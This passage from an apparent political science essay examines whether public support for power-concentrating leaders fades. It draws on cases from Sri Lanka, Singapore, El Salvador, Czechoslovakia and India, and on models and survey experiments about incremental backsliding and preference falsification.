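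Rannan-Eliya (2022), in *JVP Support Surges with the Collapse of the Economy*, used 5,428 of the institute's interviews to track how people would vote. Rajapaksa led Premadasa from October to January. They were roughly level from March until June, when Premadasa pulled ahead. Rajapaksa's support closely followed consumer confidence. Both could have fallen at the same time by coincidence, but his support had also risen in late 2021, when the economy seemed to be improving, although a wave of Covid-19 was receding then too. Rannan-Eliya concludes that neither corruption nor the president's treatment of ethnic minorities explains the fall. For most of a year, the government had forced Muslims to cremate relatives who died of Covid-19, against their religion, but most Muslims had voted against Rajapaksa to begin with.

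His former supporters did not simply move to the main opposition. By May, Premadasa's rating was −77, slightly worse than the president's. Many people said they would vote for neither man, and they began to settle on a small left-wing party, the JVP, and its allies only in June. The JVP's best result in a general election had been 9 percent, but its leader won the presidency in 2024.

Control of information was little use to Rajapaksa in 2022. A government can exaggerate a terrorist threat that few people can check, but it couldn't hide the shortages from Sri Lankans who were standing in line for fuel and going without electricity for up to 13 hours a day. Protesters surrounded his home on March 31 and occupied his official residence on July 9. He fled to the Maldives on a military plane on July 13 and resigned the next day. Six months earlier, he had been ahead in the polls. Parliament chose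 his successor and, in October, returned some of the presidency's powers to independent bodies.

### Singapore

The People's Action Party (PAP) has governed Singapore since 1959. In 2009, 98 percent of Singaporeans told Gallup that the government was doing a good job. Gratton and Lee cite this figure in describing Singapore as a possible case of lasting support for an illiberal democracy. Two years later the party won 60 percent of the vote, its lowest share since independence. Some of the people who told Gallup the government was doing a good job must have voted against it. They may have been cautious with the interviewer, or they may have thought that a competent government still needed an opposition.

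The obvious explanation for the party's support is its results. Income per person rose from about $500 in 1965 to about $90,000 in 2024, and most families own a state-built flat. The party also responds when it loses ground. After voters complained about immigration and housing prices in the 2011 election, it built more flats and tightened the rules on foreign workers. Its share of the vote rose to 70 percent in 2015, fell to 61 percent in 2020 and recovered to 66 percent in 2025.

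Competition is limited, though. In 2025 the PAP won two-thirds of the vote but 87 of 97 seats, partly because most members of parliament come from multi-seat districts where the winning team takes every seat. Newspapers need a government license, and PAP leaders have bankrupted opposition politicians with defamation suits. These measures discourage strong candidates and are part of the reason voters have never seen another party run the country. But a majority also votes for the PAP in districts where it has serious opponents, which these measures do not explain.

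Fear probably matters least. Some Singaporeans have worried that the government could trace their votes, because ballot papers carry serial numbers, but between 30 and 40 percent have voted for opposition parties in each of the last four elections.

### El Salvador

Nayib Bukele won El Salvador's presidency in 2019 with 53 percent of the vote and a promise to break with two discredited parties. His party, Nuevas Ideas, won a two-thirds majority in the legislature in 2021 and dismissed the constitutional judges and the attorney general on the new legislature's first day. The replacement judges let him run again despite a constitutional ban, and in 2024 he won about 85 percent of the vote. On July 31, 2025, the legislature voted 57 to 3 to allow indefinite re-election. It also lengthened the presidential term from five to six years, abolished runoffs and moved the next election forward to 2027.

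Bukele's approval has barely fallen. The latest poll by LPG Datos, the research unit of a Salvadoran newspaper, put it at 88.1 percent, down from 91.9 in January but up from 85.5 in May (Minero, *El 88.1% de los salvadoreños respalda a Nayib Bukele*, 2026). Other pollsters report similar figures. A poll by the Jesuit university in San Salvador gave him 87.8 percent in the middle of the year (Benavides, *Así ven los salvadoreños a Nayib Bukele luego de siete años*, 2026), and CID Gallup gave him 94 percent in October (Diario El Mundo, *Bukele aprobado por el 94 % de la población*, 2026).

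Much of this support is mild. In the LPG Datos poll, 34.2 percent of people approved of Bukele "a lot" and 53.9 percent "somewhat". About 60 percent named him as the best of the presidential candidates (Saldarriaga Valverde, *El Salvador*, 2026). While 55.1 percent supported his party, 41.2 percent named no party (The Rio Times, *Bukele's Party Holds 55% in Salvadoran Poll*, 2026). The share who thought he was keeping his promises swung much more than his approval, falling from 64.2 percent in January to 46.6 in May and then recovering to 57.8.

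In the same poll, 86.5 percent of answers about the president's main achievement concerned security. The official murder rate fell from more than 100 per 100,000 people in 2015 to about 2 in 2024. Half of that drop came before he took office, and the official count leaves out killings by the police and deaths in prison, but gangs have lost control of the whole neighborhoods they used to extort. Under a state of emergency that began in March 2022, police have made more than 93,000 arrests without normal legal protections. Muth (2026), in *Latest poll results in El Salvador*, notes that only 3.1 percent of respondents named arbitrary arrests or human rights as the president's main failure. In his experience, almost everyone knows of someone the police wrongly arrested, but people also remember when crossing a gang boundary could get them killed.

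By Huntington's reasoning, this success should slowly make Bukele less necessary, and there are faint signs of this. Economic problems now lead the list of his failures, and Diario Co Latino's *Encuesta refleja demanda de equilibrio político y abre debate sobre el futuro* (2026) describes a poll that suggested some demand for more balance in the legislature. But by repeatedly renewing the emergency, the government tells people that the danger is not over, as the censors do in Gratton and Lee's model. It has also removed data on hospitals and schools from its websites, so, as Muth points out, nobody can check whether the services people praise have improved.

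Competition has almost disappeared. Only 3.2 percent of respondents intended to vote for an opposition candidate for president, and each of those candidates was unknown to at least 60 percent. Fear may also raise the approval figures, since critics have gone into exile and the police can arrest almost anyone. But fear can't be the whole explanation, because Muth finds that Bukele's approval has stayed between 80 and 90 percent throughout his time in office, including the first two years, when his opponents still controlled the legislature and the courts could still overrule him. His results and public disgust with the old parties made him popular, but it is hard to tell how popular he would be now if he faced real competition and an independent press.

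### Does support always turn?

People who claim that support always turns rarely give a deadline. Without one, no case can disprove the claim, because they can always reply that Singapore's public will turn later. The claim would be testable if it were that every centralizer loses its majority within, say, 30 years. Singapore's PAP has held on for more than twice as long, under four prime ministers. It has also kept its majority through bad years, and in November 2001, during a recession and two months after the September 11 attacks, its share of the vote rose to 75 percent.

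Singapore's elections may not be fair enough to measure support. But most centralizers make elections less fair, so excluding every such country would leave mainly those where the centralizer was too weak to protect itself. In those countries, the public will seem to turn against the centralizer nearly every time.

Individual leaders have also kept their support until the end of their rule. Hugo Chávez won 55 percent of the vote in October 2012. The contest heavily favored him, but his opponent was well known and drew huge crowds. Chávez died five months later. Venezuelans turned against his successor, Nicolás Maduro, after the price of oil collapsed.

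So the claim is false of leaders and, if Singapore's elections count as evidence, of parties too. A more modest claim is that a centralizer loses its majority when results get much worse, people can see this for themselves, and the harm reaches its own voters. Sri Lanka fits this claim, and so does Venezuela after Chávez. Evidence against it would be a centralizer that kept its majority through several years of falling living standards, in free elections against opponents voters knew.

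El Salvador has not yet shown how far Bukele's support depends on results, because the result that matters most to its voters, safety from the gangs, has not failed. The country votes on February 28, 2027, but another landslide against candidates most people have never heard of would add little to what the polls already show. Voters' response to a return of the gangs or a deep recession would reveal much more.

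## Whether people notice power being concentrated step by step

Sri Lankans turned on their president when the fuel ran out, not when parliament let him choose senior judges. Shortages are obvious, but changes to courts and election rules tend to come in small steps. Political Violence at a Glance's *The Anatomy of Backsliding* argues that small steps disorient people, who often don't realize how far their democracy has eroded until it is too late to respond.

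*Polarization versus Democracy* doubts that the main problem is voters failing to notice. In Hungary and Turkey, opposition parties and the press loudly criticized their leaders' illiberal aims for years while voters could still remove them. On this view, voters saw what was happening and decided that other things mattered more. More information would help people who have not noticed, but not those who have and still prefer the leader to the alternatives.

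### When each step has an innocent explanation

A government that wants to weaken the courts may be planning to rule without them, or it may only want to pass laws that judges keep striking down. Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg (2025), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, model voters who cannot tell which. An honest radical and a secret autocrat want the same policies and propose the same reform, but the autocrat will later use it to gather more power. Voters want some of the policy change but would hate to live under an autocrat, and they must decide whether to keep the government after seeing only the reform.

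In the version that Grillo and colleagues summarize, it follows that voters keep the government as long as

r ≤ 2b / (1 + a)

Suppose that reforms are measured on a scale from 0 to 1, that voters want a change of 0.3, and that they see a 20 percent chance that the government is secretly autocratic. They will accept any reform up to 0.5, which is more than they want, because the challenger would change nothing. They can't tell an autocrat who asks for 0.5 from an honest radical who asks for the same, so the autocrat stays in office, and voters learn the truth when he uses his new powers. If they had known he was an autocrat from the start, they would have accepted no more than 0.3.

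Voters who all oppose autocracy can still keep an autocrat in power and regret it. Chiopris and colleagues ran a survey experiment in Poland that supported their model.

In a referendum in September 2010, Turkey's government put 26 constitutional amendments to voters as a single package. Most were uncontroversial, such as collective bargaining for civil servants, but several would let the government fill the courts with loyalists. The government denied planning to do so. Somer and McCoy (2026) recall in *Alarm or Caution?* that many supporters of democracy voted for the package under the motto "Insufficient but Yes." It passed with 58 percent of the vote.

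Some of these voters saw the danger. Some distrusted the government but voted yes because they feared that a defeat would make it more authoritarian. Others knew from the polls that most of the public was content with the government, so they expected loud warnings to backfire. A yes vote is therefore poor evidence that the voter missed the danger.

People who see a danger early may find it hard to convince others. Opposition politicians want the government's job, so voters can reasonably suspect them of exaggerating. Courts and newspapers have a similar problem once the government has called them partisan. *When oversight is contested, citizens are less likely to hold incumbents accountable*, from the University of Chicago, describes a model of this by Robert Gulotty and Zhaotian Luo. An honest newspaper that waits for strong evidence before criticizing the government will publish less criticism.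 A larger share of the criticism voters hear then comes from people who would attack the government whatever it did, which gives voters more reason to ignore all of it.

A shocking event can settle an opposition's argument over how to resist. Somer and McCoy describe how Democrats in the United States Congress split in March 2025 over whether to force a government shutdown in response to President Trump's actions. In late January 2026, after immigration officers killed two American citizens in Minneapolis, the party united behind threatening a shutdown.

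### When a retreat earns credit

People may also notice an attack on the courts or parliament and end up liking the leader more. In *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding*, Grillo and Prato explain how this could happen. In their model, voters judge a leader partly by how well off they are and partly by whether that is better or worse than they expected. An attack on democratic norms lowers their expectations, so if the leader then backs down partway, they feel relieved and give him credit.

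An example with invented numbers shows the effect on one undecided voter, who rates the leader at 0 in an ordinary year. A full attack on the courts would leave her 100 points worse off, and a limited one 30. When the attack begins, she thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that it will be a full one, so she expects to lose about 80 points. The leader then carries out only the limited attack. She loses 30 points, 50 fewer than she expected. If relief counts as much as the loss, her rating of him is −30 + 50 = +20, and she now supports him, even though she would have been better off if he had never attacked the courts.

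The next table applies the same numbers to a whole hypothetical electorate. Voters' ratings of the leader in an ordinary year are spread evenly from −200 to +200, and his strongest supporters, a quarter of the electorate, welcome the attack.

| | Support if relief counts | Support if only results count |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 50% | 50% |
| After a partial retreat | 56% | 44% |
| After a full attack | 36% | 38% |

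The leader gains six points and keeps part of what he took. This tempts even some leaders who would rather respect the rules. But it works only if voters are unsure how far he will go, so a leader with a predictable party program gains less.

The polls that Grillo and Prato cite fit this pattern only loosely. In August 2019 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, obtained a five-week suspension of parliament during the dispute over leaving the European Union. The public opposed it by 46 percent to 30, and his net approval fell from −7 in late July to −18 in mid-September. The Supreme Court then ruled the suspension unlawful, and he accepted the ruling. By the end of October his net approval had risen to +2. But he also negotiated a new withdrawal agreement that month, which could explain the recovery just as well.

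Poland's Law and Justice party let a bill to ban elective abortion advance in 2016, then dropped it after mass protests. The party's support fell from about 40 percent to 35, then recovered to 38. In Turkey, President Erdoğan's net approval fell from −2.2 in March 2019 to −6.6 in April. In May, after that drop, the electoral council annulled an opposition victory in Istanbul, and the opposition won the new vote. Erdoğan's net approval rose to +1.3 by September. These cases suggest that a leader can attack an institution and recover, but not that the attack made him more popular.

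### When noticing comes too late

Voters can see every step clearly and still lose the power to respond. *Democracy and Its Vulnerabilities* (Luo and Przeworski, 2019) models how this happens when a popular leader keeps tilting elections in their own favor. The challenger changes from one election to the next, and is sometimes someone who shares the voters' views and sometimes someone much worse than the leader.

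Suppose each step cuts by a fifth the chance that a vote against the leader removes him. If that chance starts at 100 percent, it falls to 80 percent after one step, 51 percent after three, and 11 percent after ten. No single step looks decisive, since the third only lowers the chance from 64 percent to 51. Voters who keep a tolerable leader while they wait for a better challenger may not get one until the tenth step, when voting the leader out is unlikely to work.

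Luo and Przeworski call this path "populism." On the other path, "polarization," voters oppose the leader no matter who runs against him, so he can stay in office only by tilting elections. These voters have noticed what he is doing. Democracy is safest when voters find the challengers neither very attractive nor very unattractive.

This makes waiting more dangerous than it looks in the model by Chiopris and colleagues. Voters who are unsure what a government intends can learn more by watching what it does next, but each further step may leave them less able to act on what they learn.

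### What Americans thought of a rule that made a power grab possible

In *The Public's Response to Democratic Backsliding*, Clayton (2022) tested whether people recognize a measure that prepares the way for a later abuse. In August 2022, 2,914 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, read about a party in another state's legislature. Some read that the party had passed a law allowing the legislature to review the ballot count and accept or reject election results. Others read that the party had passed the same law, then lost the next election, claimed with very little evidence that it had been rigged, and used the law to reject the result. A control group read about a change that did not threaten democracy.

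| What people read about | Saw a threat to democracy | Supported the party's action |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless change | 43.8% | 58.4% |
| Law that made a power grab possible | 64.8% | 44.5% |
| The law and the power grab | 75.1% | About a third |

Most people saw that a law letting politicians throw out an election result was dangerous before anyone had abused it. But 44 percent also saw a threat in a harmless change, so some of the alarm about the law was probably general suspicion. The law was also unusually blunt, which made it much easier to recognize as a threat than a new retirement age for judges.

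Party loyalty affected people's answers more than the difference between using the law and abusing it. People were 25 to 45 percentage points more likely to support an action by their own party than the same action by the other, depending on what they had read. Over half of Republicans and nearly half of Democrats supported even the power grab when their own party carried it out. They had read exactly what happened, so ignorance can't explain their answers.

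In a second experiment, with 2,694 people, Clayton added a justification from one of the law's sponsors. Without a justification, 68 percent saw the law as a threat and 34 percent supported it. When the sponsor said the law would prevent voter fraud, 53 percent saw it as a threat and 49 percent supported it. When the sponsor said it would protect voting rights, the figures were 55 and 43 percent. Among people whose own party had passed the law and offered either justification, between 55 and 73 percent supported it. People with a college degree responded much like everyone else.

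These effects are much larger than those in the experiments by Bor and Mazepus, who suggest that skeptical audiences ignore messages they don't trust. One possible reason is that Clayton's participants read about an unfamiliar law and heard from nobody who opposed it. In real politics the other party would have answered, and a newspaper or a court might have too.

### A governor who goes a step further every three months

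Clayton's participants each judged a single scenario, while those in Yeung's *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding* (2025) followed one politician over time. In January 2024, 4,234 Americans read about an imaginary governor of their own state who shared their views on taxes, education funding, immigration and marijuana. He also belonged to their party or, for independents, to a randomly chosen one. He took six actions, three months apart, and after each one participants said whether they would vote to recall him, which would remove him from office early.

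Three of the four groups saw six actions that damaged democracy. The mildest barred election officials from accepting money from nonpartisan charities, and the most severe was a proposal to abolish the bipartisan election commission. One group saw the actions from mildest to most severe, another in the opposite order, and a third in a mixed order. The fourth group saw a governor who made six controversial but democratic decisions, such as vetoing a bill.

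| Order of the actions | Likelihood of turning against him at any given step, compared with the democratic governor | Never voted to recall him |
|---|---|---|
| Mildest first | 37% higher | 18–19% |
| Mixed | 43% higher | 18–19% |
| Most severe first | 81% higher | 18–19% |
| No undemocratic actions | — | 40% |

In the experiment, more than four-fifths of people eventually voted to remove an undemocratic governor who shared their politics, which is much better for democracy than the pessimistic models would suggest. But 60 percent also voted at least once to remove a governor who had done nothing undemocratic, probably because they had six chances to do so and no rival candidate to worry about. The undemocratic actions account for about 21 percentage points. Real voters are far less willing to remove governors, and have recalled only two in American history, in 1921 and 2003.

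The order of the actions affected when people turned against the governor but not how many eventually did. When he began with the most severe action, 52 percent of his own side voted to remove him at once. When he began with the mildest, 30 percent had voted to remove him after the first step and 46 percent after the second. Starting mild would therefore have delayed a majority against him by at least two steps, or six months in the story. No action in the experiment made the governor harder to recall, so the delay did not make the vote less effective. If actions did make removal harder, as in Luo and Przeworski's model, the same delay could decide whether a vote could still remove him.

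The result fits the explanation that people are unsure of a leader's intentions. Of the 497 people who kept the governor after the most severe action, a third turned against him after his next action. They had apparently been waiting to see whether he would do it again.

The results fit less well with the theory that a retreat earns credit. If an early shock lowered people's standards, the governor who began with the worst action should have looked better as he went on, but he lost support fastest. This is not a fair test of Grillo and Prato's model, though, and Yeung did not design the experiment to test any particular model. In Grillo and Prato's model the leader backs down, but this governor kept committing new offenses, and half of the participants had voted to remove him before they could feel any relief.

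Yeung had also predicted that a governor who started small would last longer than one who acted in no particular order, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Leaders may not need to order their moves carefully, as long as they don't start with the most alarming one.

The experiment has a more basic limit as evidence about noticing, because all participants were told about every action, in neutral words, with no other news in between. Real voters hear about a change in election funding, if at all, among stories about prices, wars and football. The government may also justify the change or control the outlets that report it, as in Gratton and Lee's model, and some changes go unreported, such as errors in automated decisions. So the experiment shows that many people object to small steps once they know about them, but not how many would have found out.

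### Does the public push back on its own?

People might respond to a long decline in democracy without following each step. In a 2020 study of 135 countries over periods of up to 30 years, the political scientist Christopher Claassen found that support for democracy rose after a country became less democratic and fell after it became more so. Researchers call this pattern *thermostatic* because the public wants more democracy when it has less, as a thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets cold. People responded to changes in rights and checks on power, but not to changes in elections alone.

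Yuehong Cassandra Tai, Yue Hu and Frederick Solt challenged this result. Pollsters don't ask the same question in every country every year, so Claassen had to estimate support from many different polls, and those estimates are uncertain. When Tai and colleagues took that uncertainty into account, they no longer found the pattern. Even if Claassen was right, support for democracy in general may not hurt a particular leader. Many Turks who voted yes in 2010 believed they were voting for more democracy.

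### Roosevelt and the Supreme Court, 1937

If small steps are hard to notice, people should react quickly to a single large one, even from a leader they like. Franklin Roosevelt won re-election in November 1936 with 61 percent of the vote and 46 of the 48 states. The Supreme Court had struck down several of his main economic laws, and on February 5, 1937, he asked Congress to let him appoint up to six new justices, one for each sitting justice over 70 who did not retire. He had not mentioned the plan in his campaign, and it would have given him a friendly majority on the Court almost at once.

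Roosevelt's first explanation was that elderly judges had fallen behind in their work. Critics quickly recognized it as a pretext, and in March he told radio listeners that the country had to save the Constitution from the Court.

Gallup asked repeatedly about Roosevelt's plan to enlarge the Supreme Court in the spring of 1937, and Gregory Caldeira analyzed the series in 1987. On March 3, less than a month after the announcement, 49 percent opposed the plan. Opposition fell to 41 percent by March 24, after two speeches by Roosevelt, and averaged about 46 percent over the period. Support never reached a majority, and it fell later in the spring. In July the Senate, where Roosevelt's party held more than three-quarters of the seats, killed the plan by voting 70 to 20 to send the bill back to committee.

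The public clearly noticed. Nearly half of Americans opposed the plan within weeks, so many of them must have voted for Roosevelt in November. Prominent Democratic senators also spoke out against it, so his supporters heard objections from their own side, unlike the participants in Clayton's experiment.

But opposition to the plan never quite reached half in the polls, and the plan may have been more popular than they showed, since Gallup had underestimated Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote by almost seven points. The Court began to uphold his laws at the end of March, and one of its conservative justices announced his retirement in May. So some supporters probably dropped the plan because they no longer saw a need for it, not because they had come to fear a powerful president.

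Roosevelt won a third term in 1940, and by the end of 1941 he had filled seven of the nine Supreme Court seats as they became vacant. Each appointment was an ordinary use of his office and needed the Senate's consent, so opponents had much less to object to. The appointments gave him the friendly Court he had failed to get in 1937, but this took more than four years and another election.

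## Hidden discontent: when measured support is not real support

Americans who disliked Roosevelt's plan for the Supreme Court could say so to a Gallup interviewer without fearing punishment. Where people can lose their jobs for a frank answer, polls and cheering crowds may show only what people think it is safe to say. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term *preference falsification* for such insincere answers.

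People sometimes go beyond keeping quiet and display support they don't feel. Václav Havel, the Czech playwright and dissident, described a greengrocer in Communist Czechoslovakia who puts a sign reading "Workers of the world, unite!" in his shop window. He has no interest in the slogan. He displays it because everyone does and because leaving it out could bring trouble. His sign makes the government look a little more secure, which puts more pressure on the next shopkeeper.

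### How one person can start a revolution

In *Now out of Never* (1991), a study of the revolutions in Eastern Europe, Kuran assumes that each person weighs the danger of openly opposing the government against the loss of self-respect from hiding their views. The danger falls as more people openly oppose the government, and the loss of self-respect is greater for people who dislike the government more. A person's *threshold* is the share of the population that must already be in open opposition before that person joins.

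Kuran's example has ten people:

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at first (%) | 0 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |
| After person 2 changes (%) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |

At first only person 1 protests, and 10 percent of the population is not enough to bring in anyone else. Then person 2 has a bad experience at a government office, and her threshold falls from 20 percent to 10. She joins, and the opposition reaches 20 percent, which is enough for person 3. Person 3 makes it 30 percent, which brings in person 4, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting and only person 10 still supports the government.

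If person 3's threshold had been 30 instead of 20, person 2 would still have joined, but the protest would have stopped there, at 20 percent. This second society is almost as discontented as the first, but it has two dissidents instead of a revolution. Macy and Evtushenko give examples in which a single missing instigator stops a protest that everyone wants.

Nobody can see other people's thresholds, so a society close to revolt looks much like a stable one. Kuran (1989) found that the Iranian revolution of 1978–79 surprised the CIA, the KGB and even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led it. Scholars were also surprised by Eastern Europe, where the American political scientist Jeane Kirkpatrick had insisted that communist systems could not change from within. In early 1990 a German polling institute asked East Germans whether they had expected a peaceful revolution a year earlier. Only 5 percent said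 yes, and 76 percent said it had taken them completely by surprise. The true share may have been even smaller than 5 percent, since people tend to overestimate how well they foresaw an event.

Rulers can make the same mistake. In December 1989, days after Romanian troops fired on protesters in Timișoara, Nicolae Ceaușescu called a mass rally in Bucharest to display his support. Ivanes, in *Streets and Crowds in (Post-) Communist Romania*, considers the rally a critical error. Unrest broke out in Bucharest and other cities, and Ceaușescu fled the next day.

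The model is hard to test because nobody can measure a person's threshold before they act. Researchers can explain any revolution afterwards by saying the thresholds were close enough together, and the absence of one by saying there was a gap. Kuran accepts part of this and predicts that revolutions will continue to surprise people. A sudden turn could also happen because people changed their minds during the upheaval, without having hidden anything before it. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need evidence of what people privately thought beforehand.

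### Looking for hidden views

One way to get honest answers about a ruler is to hide each person's answer from the interviewer. In a *list experiment*, researchers randomly divide a sample into two groups. One group sees the names of three politicians, and the other sees the same three plus the ruler. People say how many of the politicians they support, but not which ones, so the interviewer can be sure of a person's views only if they support all of them or none. The difference between the two groups' averages is an estimate of the ruler's support.

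In January 2015, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017, *Is Putin's popularity real?*) asked Russians how many politicians on a list they supported, without asking which ones. People who saw three names supported 1.11 of them on average, and those who also saw Vladimir Putin's name supported 1.92. The difference of 0.81 suggests that about 81 percent of Russians supported Putin. When interviewers asked directly, 86 percent said they did. The list estimate has a margin of error of about ten points in each direction, so this gap is too small to show that anyone was lying.

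The gap was larger when the team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021. In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023), Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues report that Putin's support was 9 to 23 points lower in the lists than in direct answers. By then the government had jailed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and people had more reason to be afraid. But the researchers also asked about figures Russians had no obvious reason to lie about, such as the late Cuban leader Fidel Castro.

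| Politician and date | Asked directly | List experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Putin, January 2015 | 86% | 81% |
| Castro, 2015 | 60% | 51% |
| Putin, March 2021 | 63% | 40–44% |
| Castro, March 2021 | 56% | 34% |
| Navalny, March 2021 | 22% | 23% |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 63% |
| Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 40% |

In March 2021, measuring support with a list instead of a direct question lowered Castro's figure by about as much as Putin's. It is hard to believe that a fifth of Russians were afraid to admit disliking Castro. A more likely explanation is that people undercount when a list is longer, which is called *artificial deflation*. If it affected both men equally, it would account for all of the drop in Putin's figure in 2021 and about two-thirds of the drop in 2022. Navalny's figures showed no such drop. If deflation affected him too, he was more popular than people admitted.

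Frye and colleagues conclude that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they can't rule out that some respondents misstated their views. Other researchers have found more misreporting when they asked Russians whether they had voted for him. His approval in monthly polls was still 85 to 87 percent in 2024, according to IStories (2024), a Russian investigative outlet.

A list experiment can at best show whether people are lying about their opinion, not what they would think if they had free newspapers and a choice of candidates. A Russian who gets all her news from state television may sincerely support Putin, but she might stop supporting him after a month of honest reporting.

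In the Philippines, Yuko Kasuya and Hirofumi Miwa (2023) found a much larger gap. They estimated from a list experiment in early 2021 that social pressure had inflated President Rodrigo Duterte's support by about 39 percentage points. Polls at the time put his approval at around 90 percent, so their estimate implies that about half of Filipinos really supported him. But list experiments can make support look lower than it is. If this one did so by as much as in Russia, that could explain about half of the gap, and Duterte's real support would have been higher.

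### Czechoslovakia, 1946 to 1989

Czechoslovakia's Communists began with a great deal of real support. In May 1946 they won about 40 percent of the vote in the Czech half of the country, up from about 10 percent before the war. In the collection edited by Moss and colleagues, the historian John Connelly calls this the strongest support any Leninist party has won in a free election. The election was not entirely free, since the governing parties had banned two right-wing rivals and voters heard hints that Soviet troops might return. But in Slovakia a rival party beat the Communists by two to one, so people could evidently vote against them.

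Connelly gives several reasons for the Communists' success. In 1938 Britain and France had let Hitler take Czechoslovakia's fortified borderlands, and many Czechs concluded that Western democracy could not protect them. The Soviet army had freed Prague in 1945. The Communists promised a Czechoslovak road to socialism, without Soviet-style violence. The government expelled more than two million Germans in 1946, and the Communist-run agriculture ministry handed out their land, houses and livestock.

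Two years later the Communist Party was losing support. Newspapers had begun to report brutality against the expelled Germans, and in November 1947 non-Communists won a student election at Prague's commerce faculty by more than five to one. In early 1948 a polling institute inside a Communist minister's department forecast that the party would win only 28 percent in the May election, about ten points less than in 1946.

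The Communists took power before anyone could vote. In February, twelve non-Communist ministers resigned because the interior minister, a Communist, was filling senior police posts with loyalists. They expected President Edvard Beneš to call early elections. Instead, the Communists armed a workers' militia, and party members pushed their rivals out of ministries, newspapers and universities. On February 25 Beneš accepted a new cabinet. No Soviet troops were in the country, and Moscow refused a request to move troops closer to the border, but a visiting Soviet official threatened intervention.

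In May, voters could choose only a single list of candidates, and the government reported that almost 90 percent had supported it. That figure is weak evidence of what voters thought, but the party did rely on real support as well as fear. About a quarter of Czechs were members. Some had joined for a job or a confiscated farm, but many young members believed in what they were doing, and some of them later led the reforms of 1968.

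In 1968 Czechoslovakia's new party leader, Alexander Dubček, ended censorship and promised "socialism with a human face". In a poll that July, 89 percent of people wanted to continue with socialism and only 5 percent wanted to return to capitalism. So the hidden discontent of the previous twenty years was probably with the way the party ruled, not with socialism itself. People may still have been careful in their answers, though, because Soviet troops had come for military exercises and were slow to leave.

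On the night of August 20, about 200,000 troops from the Soviet Union and its allies invaded. Crowds argued with tank crews, and people took down street signs to confuse them. For a few days, hardly anyone hid their views. The occupiers then forced the reformers out, and the new leadership expelled more than 300,000 party members. Many people had to state formally in writing that they approved of the invasion to keep a good job, so the government was in effect demanding preference falsification.

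Czechoslovak opinion had probably turned against Communist rule for good by the end of the 1960s, though the direct evidence comes a little later. From the mid-1970s, pollsters working for Radio Free Europe, an American-funded broadcaster, questioned Czechoslovaks who were traveling in the West. Their answers suggested that the Communists would get at most a tenth of the vote in a free election. The government usually gave permission to travel to people it trusted, so the public at home may have been even more hostile. The government also ran its own polls, and its bulletin reminded researchers not to show the results even to friends.

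On November 17, 1989, police in Prague beat students marching peacefully. Within three days about 200,000 people were on the streets, and a week after the beatings the party leadership resigned. On November 27 millions of people stopped work for two hours. By the end of December, Havel was president. In June 1990, in the first free election since the war, the Communists won about 14 percent of the vote. The travelers' answers had been close to the truth for years, but no vote could confirm them until more than twenty years after the invasion.

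Kuran's model fits the speed of the collapse well, but it fits the long silence beforehand less well. In the model, people keep quiet partly because they don't know how many others agree with them. But Czechs and Slovaks had seen one another's opinions in August 1968, when they also saw that open opposition by almost everyone could not stop an invasion.

By 1989, the Soviet Union would no longer send its army. Poland had a non-Communist prime minister by September, the Berlin Wall opened on November 9, and Moscow accepted both. Some 75,000 Soviet soldiers were still stationed in Czechoslovakia, but they stayed in their barracks. In Kuran's terms, the Soviet decision not to intervene lowered everyone's threshold at about the same time. The beating of the students may have determined which week the government fell, but a similar beating in 1979 probably would not have brought it down.

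### India, 1971 to 1980

Indira Gandhi let her opponents show their strength much sooner. Poverty persisted after she won the 1971 election on the slogan *Garibi Hatao*, "abolish poverty". After a drought and the 1973 rise in oil prices, inflation passed 20 percent, and strikes and protests spread.

On June 12, 1975, a court found Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, guilty of breaking campaign rules and voided her election to parliament. On June 25 she had the president declare an emergency. Her government arrested more than 100,000 people, censored the newspapers and twice postponed the election due in 1976. There was little open resistance. Prices fell, strikes almost stopped, and some business leaders praised the new discipline, so she had reasons to think the public was content.

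The sterilization campaign, which her son Sanjay promoted although he held no government post, affected far more people than the arrests did. The number of operations roughly tripled in 1976–77. State governments set quotas, and some withheld the pay of teachers and other officials who did not bring in enough people. An official inquiry later counted 1,774 deaths linked to the operations. Newspapers could not report the abuses freely, but villagers knew what had happened to their neighbors.

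On January 18, 1977, Gandhi unexpectedly called an election for March. She released most of her leading opponents and relaxed censorship.

| Election | Congress share of the vote | Congress seats |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 43.7% | 352 of 518 |
| 1977 | 34.5% | 154 of 542 |
| 1980 | 42.7% | 353 of 529 |

Gandhi and her son both lost their seats. But Congress's share of the vote fell by only about nine points, much less than its loss of seats suggests. Several parties had divided the opposition vote in 1971, but most of them fought the 1977 election together as the Janata party, which won about 41 percent of the vote.

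A popular explanation for her decision is that her own censorship misled her. After she silenced the press, she heard only from officials who told her what she wanted to hear, and her intelligence service reportedly predicted a comfortable win. She very probably did expect to win, since a leader who expects to lose rarely frees her rivals and lets them campaign.

It is less clear that censorship caused her mistake. Officials flatter their superiors in countries with a free press too. And a forecast of victory may have been reasonable in January 1977, when the opposition parties had not yet joined forces and many of their leaders were still in jail. A party can win comfortably with a third of the vote if its opponents are divided, as the Bharatiya Janata Party did in 2014, when it won a majority of India's seats with 31 percent. No survey in January could have measured the effect of Jagjivan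 Ram, a senior minister, leaving Congress in February to join the opposition campaign.

Gandhi also had reasons to hold an election apart from any forecast of the result. The economy had improved, and waiting might have made her position worse. Criticism from abroad bothered her, especially when it came from people who had admired her father, Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister. Pakistan's leader had just called an election, which made India's delay look bad. P. N. Dhar, who ran her office, thought she missed the crowds of 1971. These explanations are compatible, and most would also apply to a well-informed leader. Censorship probably made her overconfident, but there is no good evidence that she would have put off the election without it.

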